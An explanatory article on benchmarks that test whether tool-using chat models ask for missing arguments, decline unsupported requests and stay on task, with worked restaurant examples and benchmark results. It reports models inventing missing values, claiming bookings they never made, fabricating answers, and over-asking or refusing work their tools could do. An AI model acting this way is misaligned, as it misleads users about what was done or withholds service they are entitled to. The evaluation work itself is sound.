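# Measuring whether a chat model asks for missing information, declines what it cannot do and stays on task

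## Tools, required arguments and the kinds of correct reply

A chat model is a language model that people use by exchanging messages with it. On its own it can only write text, so developers connect it to tools, which are external functions such as a booking service or a weather lookup. The model writes the name of a tool and the values the tool needs, and ordinary software runs the tool. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability function calling or tool use. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out that most tests of this ability focus on whether the model called the correct tool with the correct values.

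When users leave out details, ask for something none of the tools can do, or go off topic, a tool call is usually a mistake. The model should instead ask for the missing details, say that it cannot do the task, or reply conversationally. These replies are harder to grade than tool calls because many different wordings would be equally good. Researchers also disagree on what to call these cases.

### How a tool call works

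The developer who builds an assistant sends the model a list of tool specifications along with the conversation. Each specification gives the tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does, and its arguments, meaning the values it takes. Here is one for a tool that books restaurant tables, in roughly the notation of OpenAI's *Function calling* guide:

```
{
  "name": "reserve_table",
  "description": "Books a table at a restaurant.",
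  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "restaurant": {"type": "string"},
      "date":       {"type": "string"},
      "time":       {"type": "string"},
      "party_size": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["restaurant", "date", "time", "party_size"]
  }
}
```

The "required" line lists the required arguments, which are the values the tool needs before it can run. All other arguments are optional. In the example weather tool in Anthropic's *Define tools*, the location is required and the temperature unit is optional, so a question about the weather in San Francisco is complete even if it doesn't specify a unit.

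OpenAI divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model the user's message and the specifications. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the tool's code, then sends the model a second request containing the output. The model then replies to the user or makes another call. The specifications reach the model as text in the system message, the standing instructions that precede the conversation.

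The list of required arguments can include some that are really optional. OpenAI recommends a strict mode that makes calls conform to the specification, and this mode obliges the developer to mark every argument as required. Optional arguments are then marked as required but accept an empty value. A tester who overlooked this would expect the model to ask users which temperature unit they prefer. Even when an argument is truly required, its value may appear in an earlier message, or another tool may be able to look it up. The model should ask a slot question, which asks the user for a missing required argument, only when it cannot get the value from the conversation or another tool.

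Developers can also force a tool call. One OpenAI setting requires the model to call at least one tool, so it can't respond with a question instead. Anthropic offers similar settings on some models, but several of its current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return an error if a developer uses those settings. A test of whether a model asks or declines makes sense only under the default setting, which lets the model reply without calling a tool.

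### A conversation about a restaurant

Suppose an assistant has two tools: reserve_table, which takes the four required arguments above, and get_weather, which takes a city and a date. The system message includes today's date, so the model can work out which date "Friday" refers to.

The user asks for a table at Da Nino on Friday. The request gives the restaurant and the date but not the time or the party size. The right reply is a slot question asking for both. The typical wrong reply immediately calls reserve_table for two people at 19:00, using plausible values that the user never gave.

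The user answers that the booking is for four people at eight o'clock, so the model now has every required argument. The correct reply is to call the booking service and, once it returns a confirmation, give the user the details. If the model says the table is booked without having made the call, its reply is wrong but can look exactly like a correct one, and the user can't tell the difference until Friday.

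Next the user asks for a taxi to the restaurant. This is an unsupported request, meaning that none of the available tools can serve it. The assistant should say that it cannot order taxis, and might suggest calling a taxi firm. The typical wrong reply is to agree and ask for a pick-up address, which is a well-formed slot question, but no tool can use the answer.

Then the user asks who won last night's football match. Neither tool returns match results, and the model's training ended before the match, so making up a score is wrong in every setting. The right reply depends on the assistant's role. If the system message limits it to bookings, it should steer politely back to the dinner. A general-purpose assistant with the same two tools should say it cannot look up the result, and may well go on to chat about football, since steering away would be needlessly stiff.

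Developers have deliberately left this adjustable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks instructions in the order platform, developer, user. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* tells developers that they can use the system prompt to shift the boundary between calling a tool and replying directly. So if a test item gives only the football question and two tool specifications, its answer key just reflects what its author had in mind. The taxi turn mostly avoids this problem, because getting to dinner is close enough to the task that an honest "I can't do that" suits either assistant.

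Last, the user asks what the weather in Turin will be on the evening of the dinner. The model should call get_weather with Turin and Friday's date, then report the forecast. The typical mistake is to ask which day the user means, even though the date is already known from the booking.

### The four reply types

This conversation contains all four of the reply types in common use, a scheme that Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *FunctionChat-Bench*, set out for Korean tool-use dialogues:

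- a tool call, which goes to the tool and not to the user;
- a report of a result, which tells the user what the tool returned;
- a slot question;
- a reply without a tool, to small talk or to an unsupported request.

The last type covers different kinds of reply. Ross and colleagues also use four categories, but theirs are different: a tool call, a follow-up question, a statement that the model is unable to answer, and a direct answer in text. They leave out reports of results and split the reply without a tool into the last two categories. In their test the direct answer is always wrong, because they kept only questions that need a tool. A direct answer would be wrong for the football result too. If the user had instead asked how the offside rule works, a general-purpose assistant could have answered from its training, and claiming inability would have been wrong.

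Lee and colleagues call the fourth type "relevance detection", and a model passes these items in their benchmark by not calling a tool. The label has caused some confusion, because the Berkeley leaderboard has a category of the same name in which the model must call one. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) describes the leaderboard's relevance detection as finding the one relevant function in a list and calling it, while "irrelevance detection" covers requests that no listed tool fits. In 2024, however, Lee and colleagues described the leaderboard's "function relevance detection" as a test of what a model does when the function on offer is unsuitable. A high relevance-detection score can therefore mean that a model calls tools when it should or that it refrains when it should, so the score can't be interpreted without knowing which benchmark it comes from.

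### Slots and scope before large language models

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the word "slot" to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. GUS used frames, which resemble forms, and the slots are the blanks to fill in. A frame for booking a flight has slots such as the origin, destination and departure date, and a designer could write a question for each one in advance. Early commercial systems asked questions until every slot was full, then queried the database and reported back. Cohen (2018), in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research*, illustrates the same design with the date, time and party size of a restaurant reservation.

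In such a system, program code loops through the empty slots and prompts the user for each one. It may misunderstand an answer, but it will not skip the question and assume a booking is for two. A chat model has no such loop unless a developer builds one around it. It may ask for a missing time or make a call with an invented one, so tests are needed to check that it asks.

Researchers were training systems to ask for missing information before the current generation of models. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, a 2016 paper on restaurant booking, included a task in which the user's request contained from none to four of the required fields, and the bot had to ask for the others before issuing its call. It asked in a fixed order, so there was a single predictable next question. Evaluators of chat models, by contrast, have to accept "what time, and for how many?" and every sensible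 rewording of it, including two separate questions in either order.

They also have to handle users who don't directly supply the information requested. Cohen complained that slot-filling systems expected simple answers like "7pm". In Cohen's example, the user is asked for a time and replies by asking for the earliest one available, and the user and the system then agree on a time.

Researchers have studied unsupported requests separately, as out-of-scope intent detection. An intent is what the user wants done, chosen from a fixed list of things the system supports, and a message that matches nothing on the list is out of scope. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected 22,500 short queries covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that fitted none of them. The best classifier, built on the language model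 BERT, sorted at least 96% of the in-scope queries correctly in most set-ups, but no system detected more than 66% of the out-of-scope queries, even with extra training examples.

The labels depend on a fixed list of 150 intents. "How are my sports teams doing" is out of scope because no intent covers it, but a request for a joke about politicians is in scope because telling jokes is on the list. A chat model gets no such list, only tool specifications and whatever the developer wrote in the system message.

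### Acting on a guess, and asking or refusing needlessly

Models that reply wrongly in these situations tend either to act when they should have asked or declined, or to do the reverse. In the first case, a model may invent a missing value or use a tool for something it cannot do. For example, Anthropic's documentation describes a user who asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, when the weather tool requires a location. Anthropic says Claude Opus models are much more likely to ask for the location, while Claude Sonnet might guess, for instance by calling the tool with New York.

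A guess like that does little harm, because the user sees the wrong city in the reply and corrects it. A guessed reservation is worse, because booking a table is a world-changing call, which alters something, while a lookup only reads information. The user may not notice the mistake until four people arrive at eight and find that their table was booked for two people at seven.

The opposite error is needless caution, where the model asks for something it already has, could look up or does not need (over-asking), or refuses a request that one of its tools could serve. Lee and colleagues found a model that asked for Junhyuk's name when the user had asked for Junhyuk's birthday. Over-asking takes up the user's time and tries their patience. Jurafsky and Martin treat longer dialogues as less efficient, and they describe explicit confirmation, where the system repeats a request and asks whether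 it is correct, as time-consuming and awkward.

Larson and colleagues argued that accepting an out-of-scope query is worse than rejecting a supported one. Accepting it gives the user a completely wrong response, while a needless fallback message only prompts the user to try again or explains what the system supports. That seems right for the systems they studied. It is less convincing for a fluent assistant that says it cannot book tables when it can, because a user who believes this has no reason to try again and can lose the service entirely.

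Older speech systems handled the trade-off by varying their reply with their confidence that they had understood the user. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three confidence thresholds. Below the lowest, the system rejects the utterance. Between the lowest and the middle threshold, it asks for explicit confirmation. Between the middle and the highest, it confirms in passing while asking the next question, and above the highest it does not confirm.

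Confidence is only half of the calculation, though. Suppose a guess has probability $p$ of being right, a wrong guess costs the user $W$, and a question costs $A$. If a right guess costs nothing, asking is the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,W > A.$$

For the temperature unit in San Francisco, $p$ is close to 1 and $W$ is trivial, so the model should pick Fahrenheit. For the size of a dinner party, $p$ is low and $W$ may be a spoiled evening. Most benchmarks have not tried to measure $W$. According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), the earlier state-based function-calling benchmarks, including the Berkeley leaderboard, do not declare what a function does or count calls that were unnecessary, repeated or unconfirmed.

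## Testing whether a model notices a missing argument

Most test makers remove one required argument from a request that a tool could serve, then check whether the model asks for it or guesses.

### Making a test item

The test maker starts with a complete request, such as "Book Da Nino for four people on Friday at eight", for which the correct reserve_table call is easy to write down. They then remove a required argument, such as the party size, which leaves "Book Da Nino on Friday at eight". The expected reply is now a slot question such as "How many people is the booking for?", and calling reserve_table is wrong.

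Ross and colleagues automated this for their benchmark, When2Call. They started with human-written questions from the Berkeley leaderboard, each with a known correct call. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, sorted the questions by what was needed to answer them, and the researchers discarded those that could be answered with a calculator or public information. For each remaining question, a script read the tool's specification and chose one required argument to remove. Mixtral rewrote the question without that argument, with instructions to keep every other value and avoid stand-ins such as "a specific date". It then wrote a question asking for the missing argument. The items were much more consistent because the script chose the argument, so Mixtral did not have to interpret the specification.

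Each item also needs wrong replies. Mixtral wrote one saying that the assistant cannot help, and another answering directly, in which it was allowed to guess any missing information. The slot question and a tool call bring the total to four candidate replies.

Ross and colleagues left out tools with only one required argument. Removing the company from a request for a share price, for example, leaves only "What is the current stock price?", which they considered an empty question. The missing argument is probably easy to notice in a request with so little detail. But people send messages like Anthropic's "What's the weather?", and When2Call doesn't test how models handle them.

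The researchers then checked 50 items of each type by hand. They found no faults in the questions with a missing argument, though 3 of the 50 slot questions asked the user to confirm something already given. Nine of the 50 questions written to be unanswerable had faults. The paper gives overall question quality as 82% in one place and 92% in another. The 82% figure looks like a slip, because it is the rate for the unanswerable questions alone, and nine faults in 100 questions would give 91%.

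Longer conversations are harder to edit. For *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 find and remove the critical information from conversations in two older tool-use datasets, APIBank and ToolBench. Sometimes GPT-4 removed only a detail that the tool didn't need, or cut one of several requests and left others that could still be fulfilled. Two of the researchers read every item and threw out such cases, which left 710 conversations that lacked necessary information.

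Some tests continue after the model asks for the missing argument. In *RealControlBench* (2026), a scripted user supplies the value in the next turn, and the model should then make the call. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) keeps the correct values of everything it withholds, and its LLM judge gives the top score only if the model asks for all of them and then uses the answers correctly.

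### When a value is truly missing

A script can confirm that the specification marks an argument as required and that the request no longer contains it. The model may still have a legitimate way to fill it in, and then a slot question is over-asking. Several cases come up often:

- The argument is optional. If reserve_table also accepted a seating preference, the model should book without one when the user doesn't mention it.
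- The argument has a default. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, show a cinema tool whose show format is "regular" unless the user wants 3D or IMAX. The model should buy a regular ticket.
- The value appears earlier in the conversation. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the user asks about an alarm set for 6:30 on 20 March and then has to give login details. The model should use the time from the first message.
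- The value follows from context. A user asks for the time in New York and then says "And what about in London?" The clock tool wants a time zone, and the model should fill in Europe/London.
- Another tool can supply the value. The alarm tool also needs a login token, which the user has never seen. The model should get it by calling the login tool with the username and password.

A lookup doesn't always show which value the user wants. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a ticket for a film but names no showing. A showtimes tool can list them, so the model should look before it asks. The assistant in the example then books the first showing on the list. That seems wrong if there are several, because the user never chose one and a booking, unlike a lookup,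 changes something in the world. The model should offer the times and let the user pick.

It is also unclear whether a model should fill in a missing argument from general knowledge. Shi and colleagues count it as correct when a model asks which city the Century 20 Oakridge cinema is in, since the search tool requires a location. But a model that knows the cinema could fill in the city itself, and a mistaken search does little harm. That model would lose marks under an answer key that accepts only a question about the missing argument. *UniACE* (2026) instructs its judge to accept such a question, a correct inference from context or an explanation of what is missing, and to fail a model that goes ahead blindly. The judge then has to decide which inferences are correct.

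Some When2Call items may have the same problem. Almost three quarters of the items list two or more tools, and the checklist Ross and colleagues used has no separate line for values that another tool could look up.

### How models scored on When2Call

The test set has 3,652 items. The model should call a tool in 1,295 of them, ask a follow-up question in 1,062, and say it cannot do what was asked in the other 1,295. The follow-up group is smaller because of the rule about tools with a single required argument.

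The software scores the four candidate replies instead of having the tested model write one. For each reply, it computes the log-probability, a measure of how likely the model is to produce exactly that text next, and counts the most likely reply as the model's choice. This avoids a known problem with lettered options, where reordering them can change the score. Ross and colleagues also put the tool call into the format each model expects.

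They report accuracy, adjusted for the length of the replies, and macro F1. For one category of reply,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{times chosen correctly}}{\text{times chosen} + \text{times it was the right choice}},$$

and macro F1 is the average over the categories. It punishes a model that never picks one of them. The tool hallucination rate covers the 258 items that come with no tools at all, and is the share in which the model nevertheless chose a tool call. The last column below gives accuracy at ordinary tool calling on the Berkeley leaderboard.

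| Model | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Tool hallucination | Ordinary tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.9 | 46.5% | 52% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6 | 44.2% | 67% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.8 | 46.1% | 57% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 29.8 | 48.9% | 23% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.0 | 50.9% | 21% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.8 | 49.2% | 23% | 69.3% |
| xLAM 7B | 31.5 | 42.7% | 24% | 58.3% |
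| xLAM 8x22B | 34.3 | 48.3% | 9% | 74.7% |

The largest Qwen model was much better than the smallest at ordinary tool calling but no better on When2Call, which is striking even though these models are now old.

Ross and colleagues also published counts of what several models chose for each type of item, which can be used to recompute the F1 scores. The direct answer is never correct, so its F1 is always zero, and the recomputed scores match the published ones only if the average includes that zero. A model that picks a direct answer even once therefore can't score above 75. The published score of 37.8 for Llama 3.1 70B appears to be a mistake. The model's counts give a macro F1 of about 17.6, in line with the other Llama models, while 37.8 matches its accuracy before the adjustment for length.

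The counts are more informative than either summary score, because they show how often each model picked the slot question:

| Model | Asks when an argument is missing | Calls the tool anyway | Asks when nothing is missing | Asks when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 95% | 0.4% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 39% | 16% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 34% | 13% | 46% |
| xLAM 7B | 60% | 31% | 30% | 44% |

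Llama almost always called the tool. The Qwen and xLAM models usually asked a question when they should have, but they also asked in nearly half of the cases where no tool could have used the answer. Some of their correct questions probably came from a general habit of asking when a request doesn't quite fit, rather than from noticing that a particular argument was missing.

For closed models, whose log-probabilities weren't available, Ross and colleagues let the model write a reply and had GPT-4-Turbo sort it into one of the four categories. They used 100 items of each type. GPT-4-Turbo itself scored an F1 of 64.6, GPT-4o 61.3 and GPT-4o-mini 52.9. Their tool hallucination rates, from 22% to 41%, were no better than those of many open models, though this subset has only 18 items without tools. The F1 scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. GPT-4o's F1 can't be an average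 that includes a zero for direct answers, because with its accuracy, also 61.3%, such an average could not have exceeded 57.

### Training models to ask

Ross and colleagues suspected that models call tools too readily because their training data contains few examples of anything else. They built a training set the same way as the test, but from a different source of questions, and used it to train two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the correct reply. In preference training, it learns to favour a correct reply over an incorrect one to the same request. They used a variant of preference training called reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). The baseline had learned only from existing tool-calling data.

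| 8B model | Macro F1 | Calls the tool when nothing is missing | Asks when an argument is missing | Ordinary tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.9 | 97% | 27% | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned on When2Call | 49.4 | 88% | 71% | 57.5% |
| Preference-trained on When2Call | 52.4 | 77% | 64% | 62.5% |

Fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's accuracy at ordinary tool calling by nearly five points and the 4B model's by about six (57.9% to 51.7%). Preference training left the 8B model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the 4B model's by about four points. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend preference training.

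When2Call's own counts are less encouraging. After preference training, the 8B model chose the tool call for only 77% of the 1,295 complete requests, down from 97%, and it claimed to be unable to help with 138 of them, up from 7. The leaderboard score does not reflect this decline. The gain in F1 over fine-tuning comes entirely from requests that no tool can serve, and the preference-trained model was slightly worse at asking for missing arguments.

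Other researchers generate whole training conversations that include slot questions. In *ToolWeave*, Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) worried that synthetic conversations teach models to invent values, because the calls in them often contain values that nobody supplied. Their system plans each conversation before writing it and records whether each argument comes from the user or from an earlier message or tool result. If the user's opening request lacks a required argument, the plan adds a slot question and an answer before the call.

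Khandelwal and colleagues checked samples of 200 conversations and found wrong or invented argument values in 20% of those from their own method, ToolWeave, and 46.5% of those from an earlier method, ToolFlow. The rate was only 4.5% for a third method, ToolDial, but its conversations often had the wrong tool names. Training on ToolWeave conversations raised Llama 3.1 70B's score in the Berkeley leaderboard's missing-parameter category from 10.5% to 37%. Its score on ordinary multi-turn conversations rose by about as much, from 17% to 42.5%, so most of the improvement is probably in general tool use.

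Crouse and colleagues generate the tool calls first, then a user request that would lead to them. They leave some calls out of the request so that the model learns to look values up. They also add incomplete requests, each followed by a question about the missing values and an answer. In one, the user wants the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest, and the assistant asks for the down payment and the length of the loan. Training data probably needs both kinds of example, since a model trained only on incomplete requests might learn to ask even for values it could look up.

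### Noticing a gap or just calling less

A model can improve at asking for missing arguments just by making fewer calls. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point to two models with almost the same balanced accuracy on When2Call, 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma-2-9b rarely calls a tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls one on most items, including many where it shouldn't.

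To separate ability from eagerness, they borrow two measures from signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Let $H$ be the share of items on which the model calls a tool when it should, and $F$ the share on which it calls one when it shouldn't. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how well the model tells the two kinds of item apart. The criterion, $c$, is how reluctant it is to call, with negative values meaning that it calls readily.

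By these formulas, the baseline 8B model in the When2Call training experiment had a $d'$ of 1.43 and a $c$ of −1.22 when complete requests were compared with those missing an argument. Fine-tuning raised $d'$ to 1.81 and moved $c$ to −0.28. Preference training moved $c$ almost to zero but left $d'$ at 1.42, which means the model became much less inclined to call tools without getting better at detecting a missing argument.

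More recent models also tend to call a tool when they shouldn't. Shi and colleagues tested six small open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families on When2Call. Each model called a tool on more than 91% of the items where it should have. On the items where the models shouldn't have called one (the overall scores imply that these are the ones with a missing argument), the best model was right 42% of the time and the worst 2%.

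They also tried adding one sentence to the prompt: "When the user's request lacks necessary details, ask before taking action." For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised accuracy on incomplete requests from 38% to 79% but lowered it on complete ones from 96% to 68%. Ministral 3 8B lost 56 points on complete requests and did worse overall. The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, ACEBench. Adjusting the models' internal activations to counter their bias towards calling a tool had a milder effect. It raised accuracy on incomplete requests by 4 to 17 points for five of the six models, and lowered accuracy on complete ones by no more than five points for five of the six.

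Larger models also differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions per model on office tasks with information left out. GPT-5.2 asked the user something in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, because an agent can complete some of the tasks without the missing information.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests this more directly with a benchmark called Ask2Decide. The model gets planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and an operator holds facts that the request leaves out. An optimization program works out which facts would change the best plan, and the benchmark adds similarly worded facts that would not. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. So even strong models were only slightly selective about what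 they asked, at least when no specification listed the required arguments.

### Asking models outright and watching what they do

Another way to test whether a model notices a missing argument is to ask it whether it has enough information. Yang and colleagues showed models a conversation and a list of tools, then asked them to answer yes or no to whether they could serve the request with a tool call. Half of the conversations were complete, so guessing would score about 50%.

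On the APIBank conversations with information removed, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time, compared with 81% for human volunteers. On ToolBench, whose tools come from real services, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 57%, and GPT-3.5 was at chance because it answered yes to almost everything.

In the next test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 continued the APIBank conversations as the assistant instead of answering yes or no. A tool call counted as a yes, and any other reply as a no. GPT-4's F1 for spotting incomplete requests fell from 89.3 to 86.8 when information was missing, and from about 87 to 77 when the right tool was missing. But GPT-3.5's F1 on missing information rose from 36.6 to 49.9.

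This is limited evidence for a gap between what models say and what they do. It comes from two models and one dataset, and GPT-4's drop was small for missing arguments. The scores based on watching what the models did may also be too high, since a model that made up an answer without calling a tool would have counted as noticing the problem.

The yes-or-no scores also have a weakness, because a model can say no for the wrong reason. When information was missing and GPT-3.5 correctly said that it couldn't make a call, its explanation was right only 48% of the time. In the other cases, it typically claimed that no suitable tool existed. GPT-4's explanations were almost always right.

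Models were also poor at recognising afterwards that a value had been invented. Yang and colleagues showed them 100 conversations in which the assistant had made up a missing argument and the tool had accepted it. GPT-3.5 recognised that the information had been insufficient in 7% of them, GPT-4 in 67% and GPT-4o in 79%. When the tool returned an error, all three recognised this at least 86% of the time.

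When2Call's multiple-choice format is more realistic than a yes-or-no question about whether information is missing, because nothing in the prompt hints that anything might be. But the model only has to assign a higher probability to a prewritten question asking for the missing argument than to a prewritten tool call. It may do something else when it writes its own reply.

Ross and colleagues compared the two methods on their own models. The 8B baseline scored about the same on both, 31.9 by log-probability and 34.8 when it wrote freely. The preference-trained version scored 52.4 by log-probability and 66.1 when it wrote freely, slightly above GPT-4-Turbo. They attribute the difference to the model having learned particular phrasings in training, and recommend judging written replies for models trained this way. The F1 average may also explain some of the difference, because it includes an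 extra zero for direct answers, and without it the 52.4 would be about 70. Either way, a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how often a model will ask.

A more recent paper, *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), compares models' judgements of whether they need a tool with the calls they make, and suggests that the two can still differ. It shares its main title with Shi and colleagues' paper but is a different work. The open model GPT-OSS judged well whether it needed a tool but often made calls that didn't help, while GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that it needed a tool when it didn't, and sometimes the reverse. These tests were about whether a tool would be useful, so they are only indirect evidence about missing arguments.

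Yang and colleagues found a prompt that helps a model notice missing information. It has the model identify the user's goal, the information the goal requires and the tools that match, then decide whether the user has supplied enough. On the ToolBench conversations with information removed, the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 35 to 79. They tested it only with yes-or-no questions, so it may not make a model more likely to ask for missing information in a real conversation.

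## Testing requests that no available tool can serve

The user who asked the restaurant assistant for a taxi gave all the necessary information, but the assistant had no tool for ordering one. The simplest way to test how a model handles such an unsupported request is to give it tools that do not fit the request and check that it calls none of them. Software can score this test because it only has to look for a tool call in the output.

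### Irrelevance and relevance on the Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley leaderboard has the best-known version of this test, and Patil and colleagues list the ability to abstain among the things it evaluates. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes its two categories. In irrelevance detection, none of the available functions is relevant to the request, and the model passes if it explains this or simply replies without calling one. In relevance detection, at least one function is relevant, and the model passes if it makes some relevant call. The scorer does not necessarily check the values in that call. *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025), however, reports a "relevance detection" score that rewards a model for not calling a function.

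A model's score on irrelevance detection means little without its score on relevance detection, and vice versa. A model can score 100% on irrelevance detection by never calling a tool, but it then scores zero on relevance detection. If it always calls a tool, it can pass every relevance item but fails every irrelevance item.

The leaderboard's overall score counts only one of them, though. The documentation for a third-party testing toolkit, EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, gives the formula for version 4, the version that the leaderboard's March 2026 software release documents:

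$$\text{Overall} = 0.4\,\text{Agentic} + 0.3\,\text{Multi-turn} + 0.1\,\text{Live} + 0.1\,\text{Non-live} + 0.1\,\text{Hallucination}$$

The agentic part covers web search and memory. "Live" items come from users and "non-live" items from experts, and both groups consist of single requests that need a call. The hallucination part combines the live and non-live irrelevance items. Relevance detection does not count toward the score, so a model that never calls a tool gets all ten points for hallucination and loses points only by failing the ordinary calling categories.

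The relevance detection score is weak evidence anyway. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists 240 non-live and 884 live irrelevance items but only 16 relevance items, so each relevance item changes that score by more than six percentage points. Overall scores can also mislead when a tester has run only part of the benchmark. According to the page for the leaderboard's own software, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, skipped categories count as zero in the summary scores.

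*HobbyLM* (2026) describes a real model that nearly stopped calling tools. One version of the model, which has 500 million parameters, scored 77.8% on relevance and 15.3% on irrelevance. Its developers then added multi-turn conversations to the training data. Irrelevance rose to 90.7% when these made up 21% of the mix and to 95.3% when they made up all of it. Over the same steps, accuracy on simple requests that need one call fell from 22.7% to 0.7% and then to zero. The developers think the written summaries in those conversations taught the model that an assistant's turn is usually text. In deployment, they force the model to make a call whenever tools are present, so it can't decline any request.

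Larger models also vary a lot. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were about equally accurate at ordinary calls (54.5% and 55.5%), but Llama declined 79% of the irrelevance items and Mistral 46%. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports scores for Llama 3.1 8B of 44.2% on the non-live irrelevance items and 30.5% on the live ones. Different prompts, parsers and choices of items probably explain why the two papers' results differ. A 35-point gap for what appears to be the same model is a good reason not to compare irrelevance scores from different papers.

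The Apertus developers raised their 8B model's score on the non-live items from 36.3% to 69.6% by adding tool specifications to training conversations in which the assistant calls no tool. This result fits Ross and colleagues' suspicion about why models call tools too readily.

### What a reply without a call can contain

The absence of a call says little about what the user was told. Suppose the user asks for a taxi to Da Nino at half past seven. All of these replies would pass:

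- "The ride takes twelve minutes and costs €14." The model has invented an answer.
- "Your taxi is booked for 19:30." It claims to have done something it didn't do.
- "I'll order one and message you when it arrives." It promises a service it doesn't have.
- "I can't order taxis, but the restaurant may know a local firm." It says plainly that it cannot help.

The second reply passes the test, though it could leave four people waiting for a ride that never comes. It does more harm than a wrong call to get_weather, which would fail. The question "Where should it pick you up?" also passes, even though the model has no tool to arrange the ride. When2Call avoids some of these problems by sorting replies into separate categories.

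A model can pass these tests with unreadable output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a reasoning model that wrote its tool calls in a format the scoring software could not parse. The software counted the lack of a readable call as a decision to decline, so the model scored 97.5% on irrelevance, the highest of the models in the paper, but 10.5% on ordinary calls. The paper excludes the model from its comparison for this reason.

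Checking what a model told the user requires reading its reply. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to do this for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In its out-of-scope setting, a language model plays a colleague or customer who asks a reasonable question that the agent lacks the information to answer. In one case, the agent asks Huang Jie for the list of people at a meeting, and Huang Jie asks which department organised it. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the Engineering department, which it had no way of knowing. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped and asked the person who had set the task.

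The researchers ran agents in simulated workplaces and saved everything the agent could see when such a question arrived. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more questions to put in the same place. Each tested model produces only the next step, so all of them face identical situations. The judge, also o4-mini, gives 2 points if the agent recognises that it cannot answer and asks for clarification, 1 if it responds without clearly recognising this, and 0 if it makes up an answer, ignores the question or ends the task early.

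The share of items scored zero ranged from 27% for DeepSeek-chat, which the researchers could not test on every item, to 50% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o got zero on 32% of the items, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 33% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 37%. The published average scores imply that GPT-4o earned full marks on about 44% of the items and partial marks on the rest. These models are now old, so the rates don't describe current models.

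The judge agreed with human graders on 76% of 160 samples from all the benchmark's settings, and on 79% of the replies that deserved zero. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. Still, the test detects made-up content in the text of a reply, which a count of tool calls would miss.

### How close the request is to the tools

Unsupported requests are harder to decline when they are closely related to what a tool does. For example, reserve_table can make bookings but not cancel them, so a request to cancel a booking is harder to decline than a request to translate a poem, which is clearly unrelated to the tool.

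*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined the errors that three fine-tuned models made on the leaderboard's 240 non-live irrelevance items. Each model made between 6 and 17 errors, and in every case it called a tool whose name or arguments overlapped with the request. For example, one model called lawsuit_search when asked to "find out about traffic laws in Texas".

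Training can produce this mistake. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model that became worse at declining after its developers trained it on their own tool-use tasks. In those tasks, whenever a request matched a tool's topic, the right response was to call a tool. Adding requests that matched a tool's topic but not its function raised irrelevance detection from 75.0% to 89.6%, about where it had been before the training. But the model also became worse at asking for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools.

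In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) measured the effect of distance directly. They wrote 307 unsupported requests for a set of 157 medical imaging and biomedical tools and divided them into three classes. "Far" requests have nothing to do with the tools. "Near" requests are for related tasks that none of the tools performs. "Modality" requests are for a task that a tool performs, but with a kind of input it doesn't accept, such as an ultrasound image when the tool accepts only CT scans.

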